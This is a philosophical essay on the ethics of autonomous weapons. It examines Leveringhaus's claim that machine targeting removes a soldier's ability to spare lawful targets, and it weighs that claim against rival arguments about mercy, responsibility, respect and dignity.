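# The burden of justifying machine decisions to kill

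## What is replaced when a machine decides whom to kill

An autonomous weapon, once a person activates it, uses sensors and software to select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have argued for more than a decade over whether to ban or restrict such weapons. In September 2026 the 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with rules on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, agreed on a text about autonomous weapons. The text is not binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In November the same states extended the talks by two years instead of opening negotiations on binding rules, as A News reported in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

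Whether the weapons are morally acceptable is a separate question from whether they are lawful. Their defenders argue that machines could obey the laws of war more strictly than soldiers do, and so reduce death and suffering. Some critics answer that even a lawful killing is morally worse when no person makes the final decision. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022) argues that something is really lost when a machine decides. He denies that this loss rules the weapons out, but asks their defenders to show that the gains are high. Judging his conclusion requires knowing what the machine takes over, because people stay involved in more of the process than the phrase "killer robot" suggests.

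### Which weapons count

Aurel Sari (2026) compares the best-known official definitions, which differ little. The United States Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as DefenseScoop quoted it in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). To engage a target is to attack it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same words. ICRC (2026) adds that the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where, because signals from the surroundings and a generalised description of the target trigger the strike. The text of September 2026, as the Greek outlet InfoCom summarised it in *ΟΗΕ* (2026), covers one or more weapons that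 can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention.

These definitions do not require artificial intelligence, and A News notes that some autonomous weapons do not use it. Even a landmine could count, since it explodes when someone steps on it, with no operator present. But Leveringhaus, in *Much Ado About Killer Robots*, suggests that a mine is merely a mechanical device, while the weapons in dispute gather information through sensors, analyse it, choose a course of action and carry it out.

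Writers classify weapons by a person's place in the decision "loop." With a person in the loop, the weapon attacks only after that person approves the particular attack. The pilot of a remotely piloted drone, perhaps on another continent, watches a screen, picks the target and fires, so the drone isn't autonomous even though it carries no crew. With a person on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself unless someone overrides it, as when a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles while a sailor stands by to stop it. With everyone out of the loop, nobody has any part in the attack after someone activates the weapon, as with one that hunts tanks behind enemy lines with no radio link home.

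The line between on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons is blurry. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) imagines a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in an area, and classifies it as out of the loop even though its commander could always switch it off. The entry also places two defences against incoming fire, the American navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, out of the loop, because humans monitor and react so much less well than the machines do. The Pentagon avoids the problem by counting supervised weapons as autonomous too. Leveringhaus reserves "autonomous" for out-of-the-loop weapons, though he concedes that an operator's real chance of overriding an on-the-loop system may be "vanishingly small".

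Automatic defences like these technically meet most definitions of autonomous weapons, but they are poor examples of what worries the philosophers. An interceptor that destroys an incoming rocket has not chosen a person to kill, because nobody is inside the rocket. An older Department of Defense directive drew a similar line. It let human-supervised weapons select targets to protect bases and ships from very fast or very numerous attacks, but it excluded humans as targets. Leveringhaus offers another rule of thumb, which is that an automated system responds to its surroundings in a fixed way, while an autonomous one is more flexible, may learn from experience, and is therefore harder to predict.

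Militaries call software that only recommends targets "decision support". *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief, describes such systems as aids for commanders who face more data than people can review. Lavender and The Gospel, which the Israeli army reportedly used to identify suspected targets in Gaza, are decision-support systems, and Prompt Media's *ONU discuta reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) warns against confusing them with autonomous weapons. A person still has to carry out the attack, but that person may not exercise any judgement, since operators can slip into approving whatever the software proposes.

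### From activation to strike

Leveringhaus gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack only enemy tanks. Suppose an officer decides that the tanks of an enemy brigade are a lawful objective. A programmer loads a description of how an enemy tank appears to the weapon's sensors, the area to search, and the period of hours for the mission. Someone then launches the weapon.

The weapon flies to the area and scans the ground. Its sensors pick up a large warm object on a farm track, and the software compares it with the stored description and rejects it as a lorry. An hour later the weapon detects three tanks beside a wood. It ranks them, chooses the middle one, times its approach and strikes, killing the crew. Soldiers call such a sequence a "kill chain". CNAS, a think tank in Washington, lists its parts as finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, setting priorities among them,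 timing the shot and homing in (CNAS, 2021).

Human involvement ends when the tank-hunter is launched, before anyone has found a tank. With a remotely piloted drone, a pilot would have looked at these three tanks that afternoon and decided whether to fire. The people responsible for the tank-hunter decided to attack enemy tanks as a class, without deciding whether to attack any particular one.

Leveringhaus distinguishes two levels of decision. The macro-choice is the programmer's decision to send the weapon against a class of targets, and the micro-choice is the machine's selection of one member of that class at one time and place. At the macro level, he argues, the programmer decides who lives or dies, not the machine. *What's so bad about killer robots?* (Leveringhaus 2016) had already described these weapons as carrying out their programmers' targeting decisions. The complaint that a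 machine decides has some validity at the micro level, because the weapon has leeway in how it carries out its instructions, and it may be impossible to find out afterwards why it struck the middle tank and spared the other two.

Diplomats have drawn a similar distinction. The *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the expert group that prepared the 2026 text, notes that a weapon can still be autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the group's chair distinguished between planners who pick out a particular enemy formation themselves and planners who name only a category, leaving the system to determine which objects within it to attack. A weapon of the second kind still fits the group's description of an autonomous weapon, and the tank-hunter is plainly of that kind. This is compatible with Leveringhaus's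 view that the programmer made the decision to kill, because one can hold the programmer answerable for the attack and still say that no human being selected this tank.

The machine therefore replaces human agency only in a fairly narrow sense, namely a person's capacity, at the moment of attack, to judge a killing and to refuse it or call it off. Artificial agency replaces this with a capacity to act on the surroundings and choose among targets within the programming, without moral understanding. The word "autonomous" can mislead here because in moral philosophy an autonomous being acts for its own reasons, and the tank-hunter has none.

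### Permissible killing and desirable killing

The argument over this replacement takes place within just war theory, the part of moral philosophy concerned with when states may go to war and how they may fight. Most of the argument is about how they may fight. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) shaped the modern form of the theory, and Leveringhaus borrows its main distinction, between combatants, typically soldiers, whom the enemy may kill intentionally, and non-combatants, typically civilians, whom nobody may kill intentionally.

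International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, has a matching rule called distinction. It allows attacks only on combatants and military objects. Bombing a munitions factory can be lawful under this rule even if the pilot foresees that people living nearby will die, as long as their deaths are not part of the attack's purpose. A further rule, proportionality, forbids the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

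A person is liable to attack if they have no moral claim against it in the circumstances. On Walzer's view, being a combatant is enough. Other theorists, including Jeff McMahan, reject this and base liability on what the person has done, above all on whether they are responsible for an unjust threat. Leveringhaus follows Walzer for convenience and thinks that many of the same problems arise on either view.

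If the crew of the middle tank were asleep beside it, they would still be liable to attack on Walzer's view, so killing them would be permissible. It would break no rule and violate none of their rights. Whether it would be desirable is a separate question. A gunner who spared them would do them no wrong, and many people would think better of him. Leveringhaus relies on this distinction between what is permissible and what is desirable. He points out that combatants often die because they were in the wrong place at the wrong time, without having done anything.

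If it is better that some permissible killings do not happen, that counts against a weapon that cannot hold back. Philosophers call this a pro tanto reason, one that counts for or against an act but that other reasons can outweigh. For example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch is a pro tanto reason to go. A neighbour's heart attack outweighs it, though breaking the promise is still a small loss. An absolute prohibition, by contrast, holds however large the benefit of breaking it.

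### A high bar, and who has to clear it

Leveringhaus treats the loss of human agency as a pro tanto reason against autonomous weapons. He reasons that killing an enemy combatant by machine breaks no duty to that combatant, so it may be permissible to give up having human soldiers at the point of attack if machines would save enough lives. But he argues that replacing human with artificial agency has to clear "a high justificatory bar", that the burden of proof falls on the weapons' defenders, and that the humanitarian gains "must be high".

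Those phrases conflate things that courts keep separate. The side that carries the burden of proof must supply the case, and it loses if it offers nothing. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. In an English or American criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A claimant in an ordinary civil suit also carries the burden, but need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. The size of the gain is a separate question. A weapon shown by excellent evidence to spare two lives in a hundred might be rejected because the gain is too small, while one said to spare fifty might be rejected because its manufacturer's word is too weak as evidence. Leveringhaus specifies who carries the burden and says that the gain must be high, but he gives no figure for it and sets no standard for the evidence.

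His conclusion leaves three questions open:

1. What is lost when artificial agency replaces human agency in a lawful killing, and is it a loss to the person who dies, to the soldier who no longer decides, or to nobody in particular?
2. Who must prove the case? Leveringhaus names the defenders of the weapons, but someone who wants to forbid a weapon that might save lives could also owe an argument.
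3. How large a gain is enough, and over what comparator? A tank-hunter may look good beside a frightened infantryman, worse beside a remotely piloted drone, and worse still beside no attack at all.

### The machine that never mistakes its target

All of this assumes a more capable weapon than Leveringhaus believes anyone has. To pose the moral question, he grants that an autonomous weapon can accurately tell legitimate human targets from illegitimate ones, and the arguments about responsibility and dignity that he examines assume a similarly idealised machine. He calls the assumption a necessary abstraction. If the weapon could not tell a soldier from a farmer, using it against people would violate the rule of distinction, and the discussion would end before anyone could ask whether the replacement itself is wrong. However, conclusions that depend on this assumption apply only to weapons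 that satisfy it.

Leveringhaus accepts that machine vision could very reliably tell a human being from an object, but deciding whether that person is a combatant requires a qualitative judgement. In 2022 he thought machines could not yet make that judgement, and he found it hard to see how any machine ever could. He therefore expected armed forces to prefer targets that are easier to recognise, such as tanks, submarines and radar stations. This part of his position is a claim about engineering, so test results can count for or against it in a way that they can't for the claim that mercy has value.

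The doubt applies less to a weapon that hunts tanks, since a tank is far easier to recognise than a combatant, but his worry about accidents remains. He asks what assurance anyone could give that an autonomous submarine will not mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel. He judges deploying such weapons, with few exceptions, "morally reckless" because their behaviour remains partly unpredictable. Better engineering might one day meet this safety objection, but there would still be nobody at the point of attack who could decide to spare a sleeping crew.

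## The loss of the ability to refrain from killing

A gunner who found the tank crew asleep might have let them live. Soldiers have occasionally done this, and Michael Walzer collected several examples in *Just and Unjust Wars*. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) quotes one that he took from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier, probably a messenger, climbed out of a trench and ran along its edge in plain view. He was half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot. Pity was only part of the reason, since he admitted that he was a bad marksman and would probably have missed at that distance. But he also wrote that he had come to shoot at "Fascists", and that a man holding up his trousers is "visibly a fellow-creature".

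Another of Walzer's cases comes from Anzio, Italy, during the Second World War. Some British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed to their fire. They argued about whether to kill him and decided to scare him away. Heller, a professor of international law, retells this story in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* and doubts that the soldiers did the right thing. He expects machines eventually to fight more humanely than people do.

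Both men were lawful targets. As Heller explains, only surrender, capture or a wound would have protected them. Walzer accepted that the rules of war allow killing soldiers who are bathing, smoking or holding up their trousers. He still thought the refusals to kill were important, because a soldier who holds back recognises the enemy as someone whose life is worth as much as his own.

### Four premises

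Leveringhaus makes his argument from human agency in his 2016 book *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons*, in "What's so bad about killer robots?" and in the 2022 chapter. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. A soldier at the point of force can decline to kill an enemy whom he may kill.
2. Declining is sometimes morally better than killing, even though the enemy has no right to mercy.
3. Once someone has activated an out-of-the-loop weapon, nobody can decline to kill the particular person it selects.
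4. The ability to decline is worth having.
5. Therefore, replacing the soldier with such a weapon sacrifices something of worth, even if the killing violates nobody's rights.

In his article, as Shany and Shereshevsky quote it, Leveringhaus observes that an autonomous weapon cannot put down its gun out of pity for "a fellow human being with one life to live". He writes in his chapter that "rights do not always tell the whole moral story", and he does not claim that the enemy has a right to this pity.

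Much depends on how one understands the claim that the ability to refrain from killing is worth having. On one reading, the ability matters because of what people do with it. Suppose, for illustration, that soldiers would spare two of every hundred lawful targets. If machines replaced them in attacks on a thousand such targets, the machines would kill twenty people whom the soldiers would have spared. The loss would be those twenty lives, minus any harm those people would have gone on to do.

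On another reading, the ability matters even when the soldier shoots. Leveringhaus seems to hold this view too. *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Cantrell, 2019) quotes a passage in which he locates the value of human agency in "the possibility of engaging in an alternative course of action", and he believes that keeping this freedom in war is essential to keeping "our humanity". If he is right, the loss falls at least partly on the people who fight and on the society that sends them, and it occurs in all thousand attacks.

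*No Right To Mercy* (Zając, 2020) classifies this part of the 2016 book as an argument about consequences. A machine will always attack what it identifies as a legitimate target, so it will never refuse an order because the order is immoral or the whole war is unjust. Human troops sometimes do refuse, and their reluctance makes unjust wars harder to fight. This benefit extends well beyond mercy for an individual enemy soldier. An army could in principle obtain it in some other way, which isn't true of a good that consists in a person's freedom to choose.

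### Who decides, and when

Some philosophers doubt that the machine replaces anyone's agency. Robillard, in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, poses a dilemma and concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". If an autonomous weapon is a genuine agent, able to guide itself by moral reasons, it bears responsibility for what it does. It might also have rights or interests, in which case switching it off or making it fight people's wars could be a serious wrong. If it isn't a genuine agent, the people who designed and deployed it are responsible for any harm, to the extent that they should have foreseen it and could have acted otherwise. Robillard favours this second account.

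He is disputing the claim that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible, which is not Leveringhaus's complaint, but his objection seems to damage Leveringhaus's argument too. If the weapon is merely the means by which people kill, human agency is present throughout and the machine has not replaced it. Heller similarly argues that a person decides to kill by choosing the rule the weapon applies, for example to fire if a camera image matches a stored image with a probability above 95 per cent and otherwise to keep searching.

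Leveringhaus agrees with nearly all of this and also attributes the decision to the programmer, but he still thinks it is bad that machines replace human agency. He objects to the timing, because a decision made in advance can't respond to reasons that appear later, even if a human being made it and answers for it. An officer who launches the tank-hunter at noon has decided to kill tank crews, but he doesn't know that at three o'clock one of the crews will be asleep in the grass. Orwell had also made a general decision beforehand, since he had come to Spain to shoot Fascists, but he changed his mind when he saw one particular man.

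Robillard also holds that it makes no moral difference whether software or an office full of workers carries out a set of decision procedures. That may be right about responsibility, but the difference matters for mercy, because any of the workers might read a file and refuse to approve the killing.

Robillard's objection is stronger against a related argument, that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity, than against Leveringhaus's. Sparrow (2016) admits in *Robots and Respect* that the strongest version of the related argument depends on regarding the robot itself as doing the killing. Leveringhaus's argument requires only that nobody can call off the killing.

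### Bombers, missiles and torpedoes

Many existing weapons give their users little chance to reconsider. Leveringhaus gives the example of NATO pilots in the 1999 Kosovo war, who flew at 15,000 feet, bombed the coordinates they were given, and returned to base without seeing the people below. Heller adds soldiers who fire rockets at targets 50 miles away, and drone operators to whom people on the ground look like little more than smudges on a screen. He considers the appeal to compassion outdated because it assumes a soldier who can look the enemy in the eye.

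Some of Heller's other examples involve even less human choice. The Mark 46 torpedo, which entered service in the early 1960s, seeks any submarine within range after a helicopter crew fires it at a sonar contact. During the Cold War, the CAPTOR mine sat in deep water and fired a torpedo at any submarine whose sound matched a Soviet one. Infantry and artillery use "barrage fire", which fills an area with shells or bullets without aiming at anyone in particular.

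Leveringhaus replies that the bomber pilot still has to decide whether to push the button, whereas an out-of-the-loop weapon removes human agency entirely after deployment. This is a fair answer about the pilot, but not about the torpedo or the mine, since nobody can spare the submarine once the weapon is in the water. Leveringhaus accepts that if operators have hardly any chance to reconsider, many established weapons are "more morally problematic than commonly assumed".

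The long acceptance of torpedoes could mean that the loss is small or, as Leveringhaus concludes, that armies have been too relaxed about it. The examples alone don't settle which, but they make it hard to treat the loss as all or nothing. The room for mercy depends on how late a person makes the last decision and how much they can see then. The bomber pilot decides late but sees almost nothing, while a drone pilot circling above the three tanks could watch the crew lie down to sleep. Replacing the drone pilot with an autonomous weapon would therefore remove a good deal of room for mercy, replacing the bomber pilot would remove much less, and replacing a CAPTOR mine would remove none.

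### Restraint by design

Perhaps engineers could build some restraint into the machine. In a master's thesis in philosophy, Cantrell takes up the roboticist Ronald Arkin's idea of an "ethical governor", software that limits a weapon's use of force. Cantrell's version would make the weapon try to evade or subdue an enemy first, and kill only where its rules required it to. A robot on patrol with an infantry squad, for instance, might use lethal force to stop the enemy capturing one of the squad, and otherwise use only non-lethal means. Cantrell also suggests a general rule against killing any enemy soldier who poses no direct threat to the machine or to friendly soldiers nearby, though he concedes that such a rule would not be simple to write.

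Zając points out that a robot has no life to protect, so it can take risks to capture an enemy whom a frightened soldier would shoot. The people who deploy it can also tighten its rules of engagement, the orders that specify when troops may use force.

Such a weapon might well spare more people than soldiers do. Under Cantrell's general rule, it would always spare the man with the trousers, the German at Anzio and the sleeping crew, whatever anyone's mood. If the ability to refrain matters only because it saves lives, this machine would be better than a soldier like Orwell.

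There are practical reasons to doubt that armies will build restraint into their weapons. A rule against killing anyone who poses no direct threat would protect resting troops, supply drivers and staff officers, all of whom the law allows an army to attack. Shany and Shereshevsky see few signs that states have concrete plans for weapons that hold back where the law would let them fire. They add that a machine built to imitate human restraint might imitate human fear and hatred as well. The tank-hunter could not use an option to capture, because it can only destroy a tank or leave it alone.

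Rules also have limits, even in a well-meaning army. A programmer can write a rule for a kind of case that someone has thought of, such as sleeping soldiers, but nobody would have thought of a man holding up his trousers as he ran. The programmer decides in advance to show mercy to a category of people, and the machine applies that decision without pitying anyone. Bellaby (2021) argues in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents, because their coding restricts them. If that is right, a weapon that holds its fire hasn't declined to kill in the sense that Orwell did.

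Leveringhaus should therefore make his claim about the weapon slightly weaker. People can still refrain in advance by building restrictions into the weapon, but after activation nobody can refrain for a reason that nobody foresaw. How much this loss matters depends again on why the ability to refrain is worth having. Someone who cares only about the number of lives saved should be glad to exchange a soldier's occasional pity for a reliable rule, while those who value a person's freedom at the moment of killing will think the rule a poor substitute, however many people it saves.

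### What mercy costs other people

Zając accepts that a machine would rule out mercy, and he regards this as the only argument of its kind that survives scrutiny. But he denies that mercy towards combatants is generally a good thing. His main example is the American Civil War general Ulysses S. Grant, who saw Confederate troops escaping across a bridge during the evacuation of Richmond and chose not to bring up his artillery. Grant later explained that he "had not the heart" to fire on defeated, fleeing men and that he hoped to capture them soon. His mercy put his own soldiers at risk, because they faced the same troops over the following week in some of the most desperate fighting of the war. Grant also worried constantly that the Confederates would get away and become guerrillas.

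Zając argues that an ordinary private is in a worse position than Grant, who understood the strategic situation, could estimate the danger, and had the legal authority to put his soldiers at greater risk. A private lacks that knowledge and authority. Zając therefore expects acts of mercy by low-ranking soldiers, the people whom autonomous weapons would replace, to do more harm than good on average, assuming their side is pursuing a worthwhile goal. If it isn't, he says, they shouldn't be fighting.

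Heller draws a similar lesson from Anzio. When the soldiers' sergeant heard what they had done, he told them they should have killed the German, whose friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were. The soldiers also could not know what the man would do later, and Heller notes that he might have gone on to execute prisoners of war or murder Jews. If enough soldiers refused to kill lawful targets, their side would lose, which would be a disaster if it were defending itself against aggression.

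These are serious drawbacks, and they reduce the value of mercy. But they don't refute the claim that declining to kill is sometimes better, which is all Leveringhaus needs. In the article Heller quotes, Leveringhaus grants that it may be inappropriate to show mercy to a genocidal militia about to commit a massacre. He thinks some mercy is unlikely to stop an army from functioning. Heller replies that this is true only while mercy remains exceptional, but Leveringhaus can agree. Heller's point about ignorance also counts for mercy as well as against it. The soldiers at Anzio couldn't know that the German would murder anyone, and many spared soldiers presumably never do.

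Zając himself gives cases in which mercy is right. He thinks it made sense in the First World War, where both sides fought unjustly with conscripts, and where sparing an enemy who posed no immediate threat could grow into a local truce. He also makes exceptions for children and for slave soldiers, who fight because someone has credibly threatened to kill them or their families. He cites an incident from Paul Scharre's *Army of None*. Scharre's small unit was watching a village that was a centre of Taliban activity when a six-year-old appeared, acting as a spotter for the enemy. The unit could kill the child, or abandon the mission and risk an attack by a much larger force. The soldiers didn't regard killing the child as a real option.

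Zając thinks that such cases are too rare to justify a ban, and that armies can handle most of them by adjusting the rules. For example, a machine could recognise many child soldiers by their height, and human troops could accompany the machines into complicated places and switch them out of autonomous mode. He also predicts that conscripts and children would disappear from the front line, because sending untrained people against such weapons would be pointless. These arguments suggest that the loss is small or avoidable, but they don't rule out that something of worth is at stake when a weapon cannot hold back.

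The danger to comrades counts for less once machines have replaced them. Zając makes this point about children. An army of human soldiers can weigh a child's innocent life against the equally innocent life of a soldier fighting for a just cause, but an army with machines at the front has only equipment to weigh against it. Mercy still carries a risk, because an enemy who survives may still kill civilians, or soldiers elsewhere. Replacing soldiers with fully autonomous weapons reduces that risk, but it also makes mercy impossible unless someone has programmed it in.

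Soldiers' mercy is also uneven. Orwell might have fired if the messenger had been wearing a belt. It would be ugly if soldiers tended to pity enemies who looked or spoke like them and to shoot the others. Heller lists social biases among the things that distort soldiers' decisions in general, and they probably affect pity too. Because no combatant has a right to mercy, sparing one man doesn't wrong the man a soldier shoots the next day. Still, an army that values the freedom to spare has to accept that its soldiers will often use it arbitrarily.

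### The freedom to murder

Soldiers can disobey orders by killing as well as by refusing to kill. Heller insists that anyone who counts the civilians saved by compassion must also count those whom soldiers kill on purpose, and he is almost certain that the second group is larger. Even critics of autonomous weapons acknowledge that machines don't feel anger, panic or a desire for revenge. Heller also writes that human soldiers are able to carry out an unlawful order as well as disobey it. Some roboticists believe that designers could build the basic rules of war into a weapon so firmly that it would not attack anyone it classified as a civilian, whatever its operator ordered. In Arkin's design, changing those rules would require special permission from two people.

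Taking the soldier away still leaves the freedom to murder with whoever writes the target description. Leveringhaus imagines a programmer who sets an autonomous weapon to kill non-combatants, and sees no moral difference between him and someone who bombs them intentionally. There may be a practical difference, because a commander who wants a massacre normally needs many people to take part, and some of them may refuse. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue, in an article that Heller discusses, that a machine that cannot make moral judgements cannot resist an immoral order. Locked software would be a good safeguard if a junior officer gave such an order, but a poor one if the government that commissioned the software wanted the massacre.

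It may also be possible to keep the freedom to refrain from killing without the freedom to kill unlawfully. If a weapon selected only lawful targets and fired only when a person agreed, that person could spare the sleeping crew but couldn't turn the weapon on a village. Such a weapon would need a working radio link and time for the person to think, which may not be available behind enemy lines. But the example shows that Leveringhaus can defend the power to refuse to kill without defending a soldier's unlimited discretion.

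Where no such arrangement is possible, the choice is between soldiers who sometimes spare people and sometimes murder them, and machines that do neither unless someone programs them to. Which is better depends on how often soldiers do each, and arguments about the nature of agency cannot establish that.

### A permission, never a duty

Shany and Shereshevsky, both scholars of international law, use the laws of war to defend the ability to refrain from killing. They assume that autonomous weapons could follow those laws at least as well as soldiers do. But the laws permit soldiers to attack lawful targets without ever obliging them to, so the final choice belongs to the soldier and others in the chain of command. Shany and Shereshevsky think this discretion reflects the spirit of the law, which tolerates violence in war as a compromise with bad circumstances and is not meant to make armies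 kill everyone they are allowed to kill.

In 2009, the ICRC published guidance that fighters should use the least harmful means available even against lawful targets. This would have turned some acts of mercy into duties, for instance where soldiers could easily capture an enemy swimming in a river. Shany and Shereshevsky report that important states and commentators largely rejected the guidance, so this kind of restraint remains optional and happens only if someone chooses it. They worry that autonomous weapons would replace the selective use of force with its full use, "all the time, against all legitimate targets". The late Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings whom they quote, also feared that machines calibrated to use all the force the law allows would kill people whom soldiers would have spared in moments when a killing is "lawful, but it's awful".

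Their account differs from an appeal to compassion because they value the choice not to kill whatever its motive, including principle or sheer whim. In their view, the choice matters both to the soldier, who can still depart from his expected role in war, and to the enemy, who can hope to be spared. They connect this with human dignity through the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that a person should be part author of his own life. Leveringhaus's own argument does not depend on dignity.

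The fear of unlimited force seems exaggerated. An officer still has discretion under the law to launch one tank-hunter, or twenty, or none, and to restrict the area and the hours. The weapon does remove the discretion of the person at the point of force, who knows things that the officer didn't. Shany and Shereshevsky also describe outcomes as predetermined, which is odd because these weapons are hard to predict. Even the officer doesn't know which tank the weapon will strike. A crew may or may not be hit, but no one can change their mind and spare them.

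The enemy's hope of mercy is an even weaker consideration. A man under attack often can't tell whether a person or a program is aiming at him. Heller quotes the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who asks whether bombing is any less cruel because the commander could in principle be merciful, if hoping for mercy is as futile as it would be with a machine. Such hope is worth very little to a soldier under a bomber at 25,000 feet, though it is worth something to one who can see his enemy's face. Shany and Shereshevsky make a stronger argument about a battlefield that machines control completely, because everyone there would know that no one could relent.

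### Why other reasons can outweigh the loss

None of the objections eliminates the loss. Robillard is right that people remain responsible, but they can't respond to what happens after they activate the weapon. Zając and Heller give good reasons to think that mercy often has serious drawbacks, but Zając's exceptions confirm that it is sometimes right. Leveringhaus has established a pro tanto reason against autonomous weapons, and its weight depends on the weapon they replace and how much restraint their programmers build in.

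Leveringhaus accepts that other reasons can outweigh his argument, and he has to, because under it the enemy has no right to mercy. Suppose that using the tank-hunter instead of piloted aircraft would save ten civilians but kill one crew whom a pilot would have spared. The crew have no claim to the pilot's pity, and it is hard to see why ten people should die to preserve his opportunity to feel it. Arguments from dignity can rule out this kind of trade-off, because many moral theories forbid violating a person's dignity to achieve a better total result. Leveringhaus notes that his argument is weaker in this respect. He could strengthen it by giving combatants a right to mercy, but then any soldier who shot the man with the trousers would have wronged him, and much ordinary, lawful fighting would become wrongful too.

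Shany and Shereshevsky also concede that their argument might give way if autonomous weapons dramatically outperformed human operators and considerably reduced suffering. They cite Leveringhaus as an example of threshold deontology, the view that a moral constraint gives way only when enough is at stake. That would explain why he asks for a high gain rather than one slightly larger than the loss. But philosophers usually apply thresholds to serious prohibitions, such as the one against killing an innocent person to save others, and sparing a lawful target is optional for a soldier. The 2022 chapter does not explain why losing the chance to do something optional should require a large benefit in return. Taken alone, the argument from human agency supports only the more modest conclusion that there must be enough benefit to make up for the loss.

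## Respect, dignity and responsibility as accounts of the loss

The argument from human agency requires little in return for the loss of a gunner's pity, because a sleeping tank crew has no right to that pity. If killing the crew by machine wronged them, or broke a rule about how people may kill, defenders of autonomous weapons would have to offer much more. Several philosophers have tried to show that it does one or the other. They disagree about who bears the loss, and their accounts have very different implications for the humanitarian gains.

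A loss could be something that any larger gain outweighs, a constraint that gives way only when the gain passes a threshold, or a constraint that never gives way. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, recognise only the first kind of loss, while deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best result.

### A relation between killer and killed

Soldiers may kill one another in battle but may not massacre villagers, even to end a war sooner. Thomas Nagel tried to explain this in "War and Massacre" (1972). He argued that whatever one person intentionally does to another must be "aimed at him as a subject". The act must express an attitude to him and not just to the situation, and he should be able to recognise this. A rifleman who shoots an enemy rifleman can meet this condition because he is responding to the threat his enemy poses. An air force that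 burns a town to frighten its government cannot, because it is not killing the townspeople for anything they have done.

Sparrow builds on Nagel in *Robots and respect*. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Killing an enemy is compatible with respect for him only if the killer relates to him as a person, which includes acknowledging that he might have had a right not to be attacked.
2. Only a moral agent can relate to anyone in this way.
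3. When an autonomous weapon picks a target, no moral agent decides that this person should die.
4. Therefore the killing fails to respect him, however reliably the weapon tells combatants from civilians.

Sparrow himself doubts the third step. Unless the robot is a moral agent, it may be more accurate to regard it as a tool that an officer uses to kill people, in which case the relation that matters is between the officer and the dead. The officer doesn't know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a missile at map coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. When a soldier lays a mine, its victims haven't even been determined yet. If respect is possible in those cases, Sparrow sees no clear reason why an officer who launches an autonomous weapon couldn't show it too.

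Sparrow can partly answer the objection that an autonomous weapon simply passes on its user's intention. Advocates of these weapons praise their ability to make complicated decisions without an operator, and the more complicated the decisions, the harder it is to believe that the weapon only does this. A machine might have enough agency to break the relation between the officer and the target without being a full moral agent. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins question this middle position in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They suggest that only a full moral agent could break the relation, and that such an agent could relate to the enemy as a person. Sparrow also concedes that some weapons under development will probably have no agency. The tank-hunter looks like one of them, so the strongest version of his argument doesn't apply to it.

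Sparrow therefore falls back on convention. Nobody suffers when soldiers mutilate an enemy's corpse, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for the dead man. The duty to respect the dead is real even though societies differ over what counts as mutilation. Sparrow thinks killing by robot is similar. He believes most people already feel that it treats human beings like vermin. If they do, an officer who launches a robot expresses disrespect, whatever he privately thinks of the enemy. Defenders of the weapons have objected that a Hellfire missile does the same damage whether a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a helicopter crew fires it. Sparrow answers that if the robot is only a means of killing, the officer's means include the robot as well as the missile.

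An obvious weakness of this fallback is that conventions change. Sparrow admits that public revulsion at artillery and submarines wore off as they became familiar, and that his argument would no longer hold if the same happened with robots. He expects outrage to grow instead, because people will want to preserve the distinction between themselves and machines. It can also be unclear what an act expresses. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, imagines a newspaper that sends a critic with no appreciation of music to review a piano concert. Although she does her job conscientiously, the pianist might reasonably feel slighted, or he might equally be glad of a review by a well-read writer who can help his career. An army could likewise present its accurate robots as evidence of how seriously it takes human life.

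The comparison with corpses also makes it hard to believe that nothing could outweigh the loss. An army gives up almost nothing by leaving the dead alone. If soldiers could save a hundred villagers only by mutilating a corpse, few people would tell them to let the villagers die. Yet Sparrow wants international law to treat autonomous weapons as "evil in themselves", and he gives little weight to the suggestion to wait and see how well they perform. This implies that humanitarian gains can never outweigh the disrespect, at least while the convention lasts, though he doesn't quite say so. He accepts that the case for the weapons depends partly on how much weight results deserve, and he leaves open whether a treaty would be worth the military advantage that states would give up.

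### Dignity and the mortar shell

Heyns, the former United Nations expert, thought that dignity requires taking each person seriously as someone separate and irreplaceable. In a passage that Haiden quotes, he wrote that someone must "apply his or her mind" to the particular case and sign off on the conclusion that force is necessary. In his view, a death without such a decision is arbitrary, and a machine cannot make the decision because it does not understand what it means to take a life. The person who dies therefore suffers the loss, even if he never learns what killed him.

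To isolate what the machine lacks, Haiden imagines a sophisticated weapon whose highest goal is to protect human life. It deliberates at length, risks its own destruction to avoid killing, and rarely kills anyone. Such a machine would take more account of the value of life than an exhausted soldier might. If Heyns would still object to it, his objection can't be that the machine doesn't think. Haiden concludes that the objection must be to its lack of consciousness, which prevents it from appreciating that the person in front of it has a life to lose.

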